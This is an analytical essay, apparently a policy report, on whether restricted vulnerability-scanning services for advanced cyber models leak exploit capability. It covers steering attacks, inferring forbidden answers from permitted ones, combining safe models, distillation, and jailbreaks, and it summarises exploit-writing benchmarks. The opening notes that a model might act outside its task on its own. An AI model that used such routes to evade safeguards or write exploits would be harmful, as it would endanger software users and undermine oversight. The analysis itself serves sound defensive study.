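The boundary can fail even if no user finds a clever way around it. A thief might take over a partner's account, a product might display the model's intermediate work by mistake, or the model might act outside its task unprompted. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak, it warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment" and advised customers to isolate them from production systems and the open internet. A channel restricts only the user, so the model still needs sandboxing and monitoring, whoever is using it, in case it misbehaves on its own.

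The risk argument also assumes that attackers lack an equal model. Unlike the other assumptions, this one would make the channel less risky if it were false, because criminals with their own Mythos would gain little from Claude Security. But there would then also be little reason to withhold Mythos from the public. Both developers expect this assumption to stop being true. Anthropic described Project Glasswing as giving defenders a window of time before similar models spread, and OpenAI calls that window "narrowing". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes researchers who feel that limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers using freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint does not show that those models match Mythos.

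### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the assumptions interact, not how large the real risk is.

Suppose ten malicious accounts make 20 attempts each, or 200 in total. With direct access, each attempt yields a working exploit with probability p = 0.4, so the attackers can expect 80 exploits.

In a channel, an attempt can succeed in two ways. With probability s, the attacker steers the model and then has the same chance p of getting an exploit as with direct access. Otherwise, the attacker may still obtain a finding about someone else's software, with probability o, and convert it into an exploit with outside tools, with probability c. The chance of an exploit per attempt is

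s·p + (1 − s)·o·c

The value of o depends on whether the service accepts code the user doesn't own and whether the scan finds anything in it.

| Arrangement | s | o | c | Expected exploits from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | – | – | – | 80 |
| Channel, weak outside tools | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | about 7.5 |
| Channel, strong outside tools | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 25 |
| Channel, strong outside tools, strict ownership check | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | about 5.5 |

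With weak outside tools, the channel removes about nine-tenths of the exploits, which would justify Anthropic's phrase "much lower". Better tools more than triple the total, even though the channel is the same. A channel that is safe enough at launch could therefore be unsafe a year later because someone else has released a model that is good at writing exploits from findings.

Once steering is rare, making it rarer helps very little. Of the 25 exploits in the case with strong tools, only 1.6 come from steering. If the developer made steering impossible, the total would fall to 24. A stricter ownership check would bring it down to 5.5.

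The formula treats attempts as independent, which makes the channel look safer than it is if attackers can reuse a successful method. At s = 0.02, an attacker steers the model about once in 50 attempts. If the successful method then worked every time and the ten accounts shared it, the remaining 150 attempts would yield about 60 exploits. But the formula also leaves out the chance that a developer would notice the 49 failures and close the accounts before the attacker found a method that worked.

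The example also assumes that the channel and direct access attract the same number of attackers. But a channel exists to reach more people, and some of them will be malicious. The channel loses its advantage if it attracts about 11 times as many malicious attempts as direct access would when outside tools are weak, or three times as many when they are strong. Anthropic's claim seems to concern the risk from each user, and could be true even if the total risk grew.

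The formula counts an exploit for an obscure photo viewer the same as one for a popular browser. It also leaves out distillation and public patches, which attackers can read without an account. Leaving out patches matters little when the alternative is direct access, because vetted defenders publish patches too, but it matters more when the alternative is not deploying the model.

### Compared with what?

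"Direct access" can mean very different things. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model then available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which had removed the outer filters but not the model's own refusals. These rates measure compliance, not whether the exploits worked, but they suggest that p could be high for one kind of direct access and close to zero for another.

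A channel can be much safer than direct access to the restricted model and still riskier than the public product. In the formula, a channel yields fewer exploits than direct access whenever o·c is smaller than p, which is easy to satisfy when p is 0.4. But most Claude Security customers would not have been given unrestricted Mythos. They could otherwise have prompted Fable, whose filters block much cyber work. If those filters reduced p to 0.05, the 200 attempts would yield 10 exploits through Fable, while a channel that runs an unfiltered model would yield 25 when outside tools are strong.

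A bounded channel can also be riskier than keeping the model away from everyone. Without a channel, attackers get no exploits from Mythos, but the flaws it would have found remain for somebody else to find. The channel is worth having only if the flaws it removes would have done more harm than the information it gives away.

The channel's net effect depends on how many of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited, and on how many exploits they build from public patches. To extend the invented example, suppose honest customers use the channel to fix 1,000 flaws, and malicious ones get 7.5 exploits from it. If attackers would otherwise have found and exploited 1% of those flaws, the channel prevents 10 exploits and does net good. At 0.5%, it prevents 5 and does net harm. If 200 of the fixes are public patches, and attackers turn 5% of them into exploits before users update, that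 adds another 10 exploits and raises the break-even rate from 0.75% to 1.75%.

Defenders have complained about being denied capable models. Many meet high refusal rates across the leading models because developers are trying not to give away offensive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers argued in an open letter that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, The Next Web reported. The signatories know the work well, but they also wanted access, and their letter can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented. IAPS leans toward the signatories' view, and its report warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers acquire comparable tools while defenders go without.

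*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI might change each. It concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Some of the arguments apply directly to output channels. For example, attackers need only one success, so one finding that reveals a flaw to them may outweigh a thousand repairs. But defenders outnumber attackers, which favours a service that many defenders can use. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open what balance of risk and benefit is acceptable, and wants policymakers and security experts to help set it.

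The answer for a particular channel will probably change over time. As attackers get better models, they become more likely to find the same flaws themselves, so each repair prevents more harm and they learn less from each leaked finding. But better models also help them turn the findings and patches they get into exploits, and do it faster. The answer also depends heavily on whether customers make the repairs. If a company receives 100 findings and fixes ten, the scan has also produced written descriptions of 90 unfixed flaws.

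## What theory says about leakage through outputs

A channel can restrict the form of a model's output without restricting its value. Suppose a program has 32,768 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and one contains a serious flaw. To a reader who doesn't know where the flaw is, every function is equally likely. Naming the right one takes 15 bits of information, less than two letters of ordinary text take up, because 15 yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 2^15, or 32,768.

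Those 15 bits spare the reader a search of up to 32,768 functions. If checking one function takes ten minutes, the search takes about 114 days on average and twice that at worst. A developer could limit its reports to a single number and still save the reader most of the work. A tight format blocks long outputs, such as a complete exploit, but not a short message that carries the result of a long computation.

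The standard theory of information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures how much a message reduces uncertainty, not how much work it saves. By that measure, a finding contains no information for anyone who already has the code, because the code fully determines where the flaw is. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces such paradoxes partly to the assumption that the reader has unlimited computing power. It defines measures for readers with limited power and shows that computation can create information for them. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from nothing but the rules. A scan similarly uses computation to give customers new knowledge about code they already had.

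### Inferring forbidden answers from permitted ones

Tests of AI safeguards usually check whether an attacker can make a model produce a forbidden output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this attacker a security adversary and contrasts it with an inferential adversary, who collects permitted answers and works out the forbidden one from them. A channel that never returns an exploit completely stops the security adversary, but an inferential adversary may be able to work out the exploit from the finding the channel returns.

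Glukhov and colleagues measure the inferential adversary's success by "impermissible information leakage":

leakage = p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before seeing the model's outputs, and p_after is the confidence afterwards. The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which confidence has grown and weights it by the final confidence. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the first leaves the adversary still guessing. With the weighting, the first rise counts as 0.03 bits and the second as 2.9.

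If a finding names the flawed function, confidence goes from 1/32,768 to 1 and the leakage is 15 bits. If it names only a source file with 64 functions, confidence rises to 1/64 and the formula gives 0.14 bits, even though the remaining search would take less than eleven hours. Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions, which it suits because a test-taker gets one answer. But it badly understates how much a hint helps someone who can check 64 candidates one by one.

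To guarantee safety, a developer would have to keep the expected leakage below some limit ε for any questions an adversary asks and any prior beliefs, from a specified set, that the adversary holds. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for dependencies between the answers. Even without that term, 100 answers at 0.1 bits each could leak 10 bits. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the number of queries, but Anthropic's help page for Claude Security lists no limit on scans.

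The guarantee also makes the service less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's answer with a certain probability and a blank otherwise. If a finding can leak 15 bits and the limit is 1 bit, the mechanism can deliver only one finding in 15, so the service loses 14/15 of its usefulness. Even then, the limit holds only on average. One attacker in 15 still learns the exact location, and an attacker who could repeat the scan 15 times would have a 64% chance of learning it.

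Removing the harmful part of each answer, which seems like an easier solution, requires a filter that can judge outputs by their meaning. *LLM Censorship* (2023), an earlier paper by Glukhov and several of the same colleagues, argues that filters can't do this reliably. Whether an output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no program answers correctly in every case. Attackers can also assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones.

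### What a defender and an attacker both need

A second theorem in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* covers every mechanism that keeps leakage below ε. It caps what an honest user can learn from an answer at the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leakage ε;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if one already knew the answer to the adversary's question;
- whatever the answer would teach the adversary about harmless conclusions.

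If the honest user and the adversary have the same question, the middle quantity is zero, and the user can learn very little beyond harmless information.

The owner of the photo viewer and an attacker both want to know which line is faulty, what kind of picture triggers the overflow and how bad the consequences could be. An exploit usually also depends on knowing what lies behind the caption in memory and how to get past the operating system's protections, but a programmer can add the missing length check without knowing either. So withholding the location or the trigger would make the finding nearly useless for repair. Withholding the exploit does the defender much less harm, since the main loss is proof that the flaw is real.

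The theorem counts only learning as a benefit, which makes the trade-off look harsher than it has to be. Cloudflare's customers, and anyone who installs an update without reading it, can be protected from a flaw without learning anything about it.

Leakage also depends on what the reader already has. A bare line number is useful to the owner of private code but almost useless to an outsider who can't see that code. With open-source software, both can look up the line. *SNEAK* (2026) tested language models in a game where a model has to convey a secret to an ally without revealing it to an outsider. Messages that were clearer to the ally also tended to help the outsider, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. Asking a model to write findings that only defenders can use is therefore unlikely to work well.

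Some leaks reveal information about the customer rather than the software. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalises a game in which an adversary first studies how a model behaves, then tries to infer one yes-or-no fact about its hidden context from harmless replies. A customer's threat model is this kind of hidden context, so a published advisory based on a scan could, in principle, hint at which risks the customer had decided to accept.

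Theoretical results on steering are more encouraging. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) treat each reply as a clue to whether an attack is working. They calculate that if each reply carries I bits about the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the chance of failure to ε. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, that minimum is about 1,000 queries at 0.01 bits per reply and about 100 at 0.1 bits. The formula does not hold in every case. If a reply fully revealed a yes-or-no secret, the attacker would need only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of about ten for the same chance of failure.

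The inverse relationship still held up well when Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models with attacks that adapted to each reply. Attackers who saw only the answers needed roughly a thousand queries, while those who also saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Hiding Mythos's reasoning from customers therefore probably makes the model much harder to steer, but it doesn't make the finding itself less revealing.

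### Safe systems that are unsafe together

An attacker may also have other models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that testing models one at a time can miss serious misuse, because models that are each safe alone may be unsafe in combination. In their formal version, the attacker chooses one of a set of models at each turn and sees its output. The attacker wins if one of the outputs meets a fixed criterion for harm within a limited number of turns, which can happen without any model breaking its own rules.

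The argument requires models with complementary strengths, such as one that is highly capable but refuses harmful work and another that is willing but weak. In the cases that Jones and colleagues study, the capable model can do the difficult but harmless part of a task, leaving only an easy, harmful part for the weak model. The attacker must also be unable to do the whole task unaided, since otherwise the models add nothing.

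A bounded output channel meets some of these conditions better than others. Finding a flaw is difficult, and it is legitimate for the code's owner to look for one. The channel prevents the attacker from choosing the prompts, but an attacker who wants a flaw has little need to choose them. It is doubtful that the remaining work is easy, because Epoch AI saw Mythos Preview's clearest lead in writing exploits. If other models are poor at this, the combination will often fail.

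The 2024 measurements are now mainly of historical interest. In a test of writing code with a deliberate vulnerability, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The weaker model Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% in its best combination. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the results and tested the models on programming problems that another model had written, so the exact rates matter less than the overall pattern. Combining models helps most when each lacks something the other has.

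Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse uplift as the attacker's success rate with a strong, safeguarded model minus the success rate with a weak model alone. It finds that harmless-looking requests can together give an attacker a large uplift. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that seven AI agents all completed harmful tasks more often when the tasks arrived as separate, harmless-looking parts. Uplift is a sensible metric for a channel because it measures only what the restricted model adds to the tools the attacker already has.

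Spera (2026) formalizes the argument as a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Applying it to a channel takes three elements: knowledge of a flaw, the skill to write exploits, and a working exploit, which requires the other two. A scanner that supplies the knowledge passes a safety test, and so does a model that has the skill but knows of no flaw, but the two fail when combined. Spera concedes that the logic is old and that security researchers have studied similar cases for decades.

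The theorem proves that checking each part separately can't guarantee the whole is safe, but it doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that needed several things at once, but these were benchmark tasks rather than attacks. Any new model elsewhere creates new combinations, so Jones and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests for as long as a model is in use.

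### A flaw, a technique and an ability

A channel could leak one flaw, a general technique, or some of the model's ability, and it protects these to very different degrees. It barely protects the flaw, since customers pay for a description of it.

A technique is a method that works on many programs. The finding about the photo viewer might teach someone to look for other programs that trust a length stored in a file. Programmers have known about that mistake for decades, so this finding would reveal little that is new. But a restricted model might discover a new kind of flaw or a new way to chain minor ones, and a single well-explained finding could reveal it. Patching the scanned program would not remove the danger, because the same mistake could exist in software that nobody has scanned. Shortening the explanations that pass through the channel can protect techniques, but the people who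 fix the flaws need those explanations.

No single report contains the model's skill at finding flaws in code it has never seen. A customer with findings about ten programs can't use them to examine an eleventh as Mythos would. The customer has to return to the channel for that, and the developer can limit scans or close the account.

Finzi and colleagues distinguish random from structural information. A randomly generated access key is unpredictable, but knowing it doesn't help anyone predict the next key. An algorithm's workings contain patterns that a reader can reuse. An explanation of why a function is flawed is more likely to contain such patterns than the function's number, which is more like the key. Distillation from a large collection of explained findings might therefore pass on some ability to another model.

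Evidence from chemistry suggests that this kind of transfer is possible but takes many outputs. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. This closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one on harmful tasks. More data increased the gain, and data from less closely related fields helped much less. Most of the experiments used about 5,000 questions that the researchers were free to choose, as channel users are not. However, findings are closely related to the skill an attacker wants. Even so, it took thousands of answers to transfer part of an ability, while a single finding can reveal a whole flaw.

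### Time, cost and repair

None of these theorems accounts for how long an attack takes, what it costs, or whether someone fixes the flaw first. The location of the flawed function counts as 15 bits whether finding it would take an hour or a year, and it still counts as 15 bits after every machine has been patched.

A simple inequality brings time back in. Let S be the time an attacker would need to find the flaw without the leaked finding, E the time needed to write an exploit, and F the time until the target installs the fix, with the attacker and the repair both starting on the day of the report. The leak decides the outcome if

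E < F < S + E

If the search takes 114 days, as in the first example, the attacker needs five days to write an exploit, and the target takes 30 days to install the fix, the attacker succeeds only because of the leak. If the target installs the fix in three days, the leak is useless. If the attacker's model searches a hundred times faster, the search takes about a day, and the attacker succeeds even without the leak.

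Similarly, the average search costs about $16,000 at a dollar per function and about $160 at a cent per function, although the number of bits stays the same.

These calculations assume that the attacker was already interested in the program and would recognise the flaw on reaching it. An attacker whose tools overlook the flaw might never find it by searching, so for that attacker any leak matters if the exploit is ready before the fix. A finding also reveals that the program has a serious flaw, which the 15-bit example assumed the attacker already knew.

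The developer can lengthen E by leaving exploit details out of the finding, and can shorten F by supplying a sound patch with it. Repair time is not in the leakage formula, but faster repair can make even a fully leaked finding worthless to an attacker.

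## Experiments on turning patches and findings into exploits

An attacker who learns of a flaw still has to write an exploit for it, which until recently often took weeks of specialist work. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm struck Windows machines in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

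Researchers automated part of this work long before language models could do it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng observed that a security patch often adds a check on a program's input. Their system compared the program before and after the patch, found the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. The old version lacks that check, so it accepts the input. For the photo viewer, the system would have produced a picture with a caption longer than 256 bytes. The system worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. The researchers called these inputs exploits, although such an input does not necessarily give the attacker control of anything. Brumley and Song have each since helped build a benchmark that tests language models on the harder step of gaining control.

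### Anthropic's N-day study

In a study published in June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several of the company's models recent security patches and measured how many the models could turn into proofs of concept and then into exploits. They switched off the models' safeguards and tested no other company's models.

The first set was 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. Each model worked on an isolated Linux system with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the patch, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a copy of the engine from before the fix and one from after. The researchers removed the maintainers' test of the fix from the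 patch. They also withheld the public advisory, the original reporter's example and everything in Mozilla's restricted bug ticket.

A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old engine but not the new one, which confirmed that the model had hit the intended flaw. Each model had three trials per flaw. Opus 4.5, an older public model, produced proofs of concept for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first in about 12 minutes, and had 13 within 40 minutes and all 14 after roughly three hours. The researchers took these times from the fastest successful trial for each flaw, and seem to have assumed that an attacker works on all the flaws at once.

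Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 trials per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

The models then tried to turn the crashes into exploits. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach, and it had to work only on the old engine. Mythos Preview wrote eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the others wrote none.

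The second set consisted of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that all let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine. Microsoft patched them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. The researchers supplied the versions from before and after each patch, a rough reconstruction of the old version's code, a list of the differences and Microsoft's short public advisory. To grade an attempt, they rebuilt the model's program, ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh copy of Windows, and checked whether the system crashed or the account gained full control. Another language model looked for signs of cheating.

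Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 using 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 using 13 each. Mythos Preview's first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200. It then gained full control using eight of the flaws, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of one exploit in several trials.

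At these speeds, an exploit can be ready well before devices receive the update. The Firefox fixes were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Microsoft's managed update service, Windows Autopatch, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device received the patch.

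They conclude that one person with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The results don't fully support this. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and the Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Security researchers prepared the files and built the test systems. The models also worked from patches already identified as security fixes, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's code might first have to pick these out from many ordinary changes. However, the model needed no expert help once a trial began, and most would-be attackers would find that stage the hardest.

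### What withholding Mythos achieved

The study suggests that a patch reveals a lot about the flaw it fixes, even to someone without access to a restricted model. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 15 of the 21 Windows flaws. If a bounded channel produces a patch and the maintainer publishes it, attackers can probably use ordinary tools to learn how to trigger the flaw.

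But without Mythos Preview, an attacker using the best public Anthropic model would have had two Firefox exploits instead of eight, and none for Windows. In the earlier formula, the Firefox results suggest a conversion rate c of about 0.11 for an attacker with a patch and Opus 4.8, compared with about 0.44 with the same patch and Mythos Preview. A channel that shares knowledge of flaws but withholds the exploit-writing model would therefore have prevented most of the exploits on this set.

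The true benefit could have been smaller, because an attacker isn't limited to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also public by then and, on another test, wrote far more exploits than any of Anthropic's public models. The benefit could also have been larger, because an attacker with ordinary public access to Opus 4.8 would have had to get around its filters and might have got fewer than two exploits.

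Patches are also an imperfect substitute for findings. A patch reveals a flaw that somebody has already fixed, so the patch gap is closing as machines update. But if an attacker submits another project's code to a scanner and keeps the finding private, the maintainers don't know there is a flaw to fix. The attacker can then spend three weeks on the exploit and still use it as a zero-day.

The study also didn't test a handover from one model to another. Each model apparently started the exploit stage from its own proofs of concept. An attacker using a channel would have Mythos find and explain the flaw, then give that explanation to a weaker model, which might do better with it than on its own.

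### Models that start with a known flaw

Two benchmarks come closer to this situation because they give the model information about a flaw and measure how far it gets. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for each flaw. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes.

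A model receives a short description of the flaw, the patch, the source code and a set of debugging tools. It doesn't receive a proof of concept, although some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. V8's normal defences stay on. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities, which form five tiers:

1. running the faulty code;
2. triggering the flaw;
3. gaining limited control over memory inside the engine's protected area;
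4. reaching memory outside that area;
5. taking over the program and running the attacker's own code.

Software checks each capability by running what the model submits, so the result doesn't depend on grading by another model. Each model gets three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

Every model could run the faulty code for nearly all of the 41 flaws, which mostly required reading the patch. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 and Opus 4.7 triggered 24. Kimi K2.6, the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, triggered 16. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did this with the standard test software, but GPT-5.5 did it once when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead.

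Lee and Brumley think the public models failed because they lacked the reasoning needed for the later steps. They found that failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, instead of clustering at the limit, so lack of time probably wasn't the reason. If the models did lack that reasoning, a finding would have helped an attacker with a public model trigger a V8 flaw in the spring of 2026, but would rarely have led to a full exploit.

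Anthropic also took part in this test, running all the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Cheng and colleagues count 21 exploits for Mythos Preview instead of 18 because they include a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up.

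The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger and starts at a later stage. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Arizona State University designed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to their models.

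In ExploitGym, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no patch. An attacker would have roughly the same material after following the reproduction steps in a detailed finding. The model has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a secret. A language model then checks that the attempt used the assigned flaw. In the main test, the researchers switched off the developers' filters and the target software's standard defences.

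Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the test, exploited four, even though it had a working trigger for every flaw.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attempts with standard defences switched on, such as placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GLM-5.1's from 4 to 0.

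| Test | What the model received about the flaw | Mythos Preview | Best public commercial model tested | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-day study, Firefox | Patch and severity rating | 8 of 18 | 2 (Opus 4.8) | Not tested |
| N-day study, Windows | Compiled patch and advisory | 8 of 21 | 0 | Not tested |
| ExploitBench, standard software | Patch and description | 18 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
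| ExploitGym, defences off | Triggering input and description | 157 of 898 | 120 (GPT-5.5) | 4 (GLM-5.1) |
| ExploitGym, defences on | Same | 45 | 21 (GPT-5.5) | 0 |

Results on the two benchmarks suggest different conclusions about how much Anthropic achieved by withholding Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every publicly available model. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 wrote about three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos Preview and did better on the Linux kernel. The defences probably explain part of the difference, since Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 widened when they were on. One developer's decision to withhold a model achieves less if a competitor has released something nearly as good.

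When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any attempt. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the model before it used any tools. But the researchers openly asked for an exploit in their ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against disguised requests.

In ExploitGym, models also often gained control through a different flaw from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times, in addition to the totals above. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. So a finding can lead an attacker to a weak area of a program, and fixing the reported line might not be enough to protect it.

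### Scores since the spring

Commercial models have improved quickly on both benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. On ExploitGym, the three models scored 42.4%, 30.3% and 22.0%, respectively. OpenAI tested its own models without production safeguards.

The public ExploitBench leaderboard gives the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, not the share of flaws it exploits, as Epoch AI explains. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra combines everything the model achieved in five attempts at each flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This gives a higher score than averaging separate attempts would.

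GPT-6 Astra may also have seen some of the flaws before. Socket, a software security company, relays OpenAI's warning about this and mentions a task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different known one. OpenAI therefore built a new test of V8-style exploit tasks, using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Prior exposure may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the new flaws could also be harder, and the new test seems to count only full exploits. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days during the new test.

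A test by Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, also shows a large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. An attacker with unfiltered access to a late-2026 commercial model could therefore probably exploit many more findings than the spring results suggest. Most attackers don't have such access. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused even to write proofs of concept.

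Open-weight models are more worrying in this respect, because the developer can't enforce a refusal on someone else's computer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help with exploit development. CAISI also said that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong.

In a later CAISI assessment, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in June. If CAISI calculated the score using the leaderboard's method, 32% could mean very few exploits. Running the faulty code and triggering the flaw account for five of the 16 capabilities, so a model that did both for every flaw but got no further would score 31%. A model that fully exploited a third of the flaws and failed completely on the rest would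 score about the same. The overall score doesn't show which pattern Kimi K3 followed, though the first is closer to how other models have behaved.

The gap is probably shrinking. On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the model's files by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If open-weight models become able to complete the later steps of an exploit, Jones and colleagues' argument about combining safe models will apply in full to findings from a bounded channel.

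### The model or the system around it

A model in these tests works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs what it writes and returns the results. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the ability to attack comes from the model and harness together. They consider withholding a model necessary but not sufficient, because someone else can get similar results from a weaker model in a better harness.

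Their main experiment used a very small open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. They ran several copies of the model in a pipeline alongside a pattern search for suspicious code, a hand-made collection of test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the correct line for two.

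This is good evidence that a model can get credit in a single score for work that other software did, but weaker evidence that a harness can replace a strong model. Conventional tools did nearly everything, and another part of the pipeline had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The researchers had also revised the pipeline five times against the same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that its perfect score was nearly inevitable. The test covered only finding flaws, so it provides little evidence about writing exploits.

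Riegler and colleagues therefore rely partly on other evidence. The strongest comes from AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. The same model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the vendor confirmed all ten. That search took seven days on 192 graphics processors, which is more computing power than most criminals could obtain, though a state could.

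They also point to AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the same 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI published these results on 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. The results show that a comparable model from another company can undermine a restriction, with or without a clever harness.

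The third piece of evidence is the US government's temporary restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. Riegler and colleagues interpret this as a dispute about how much the restricted model added to existing tools. By August, Claude Security was offering a similar service as a normal product, although this kind of output had apparently alarmed the government in June.

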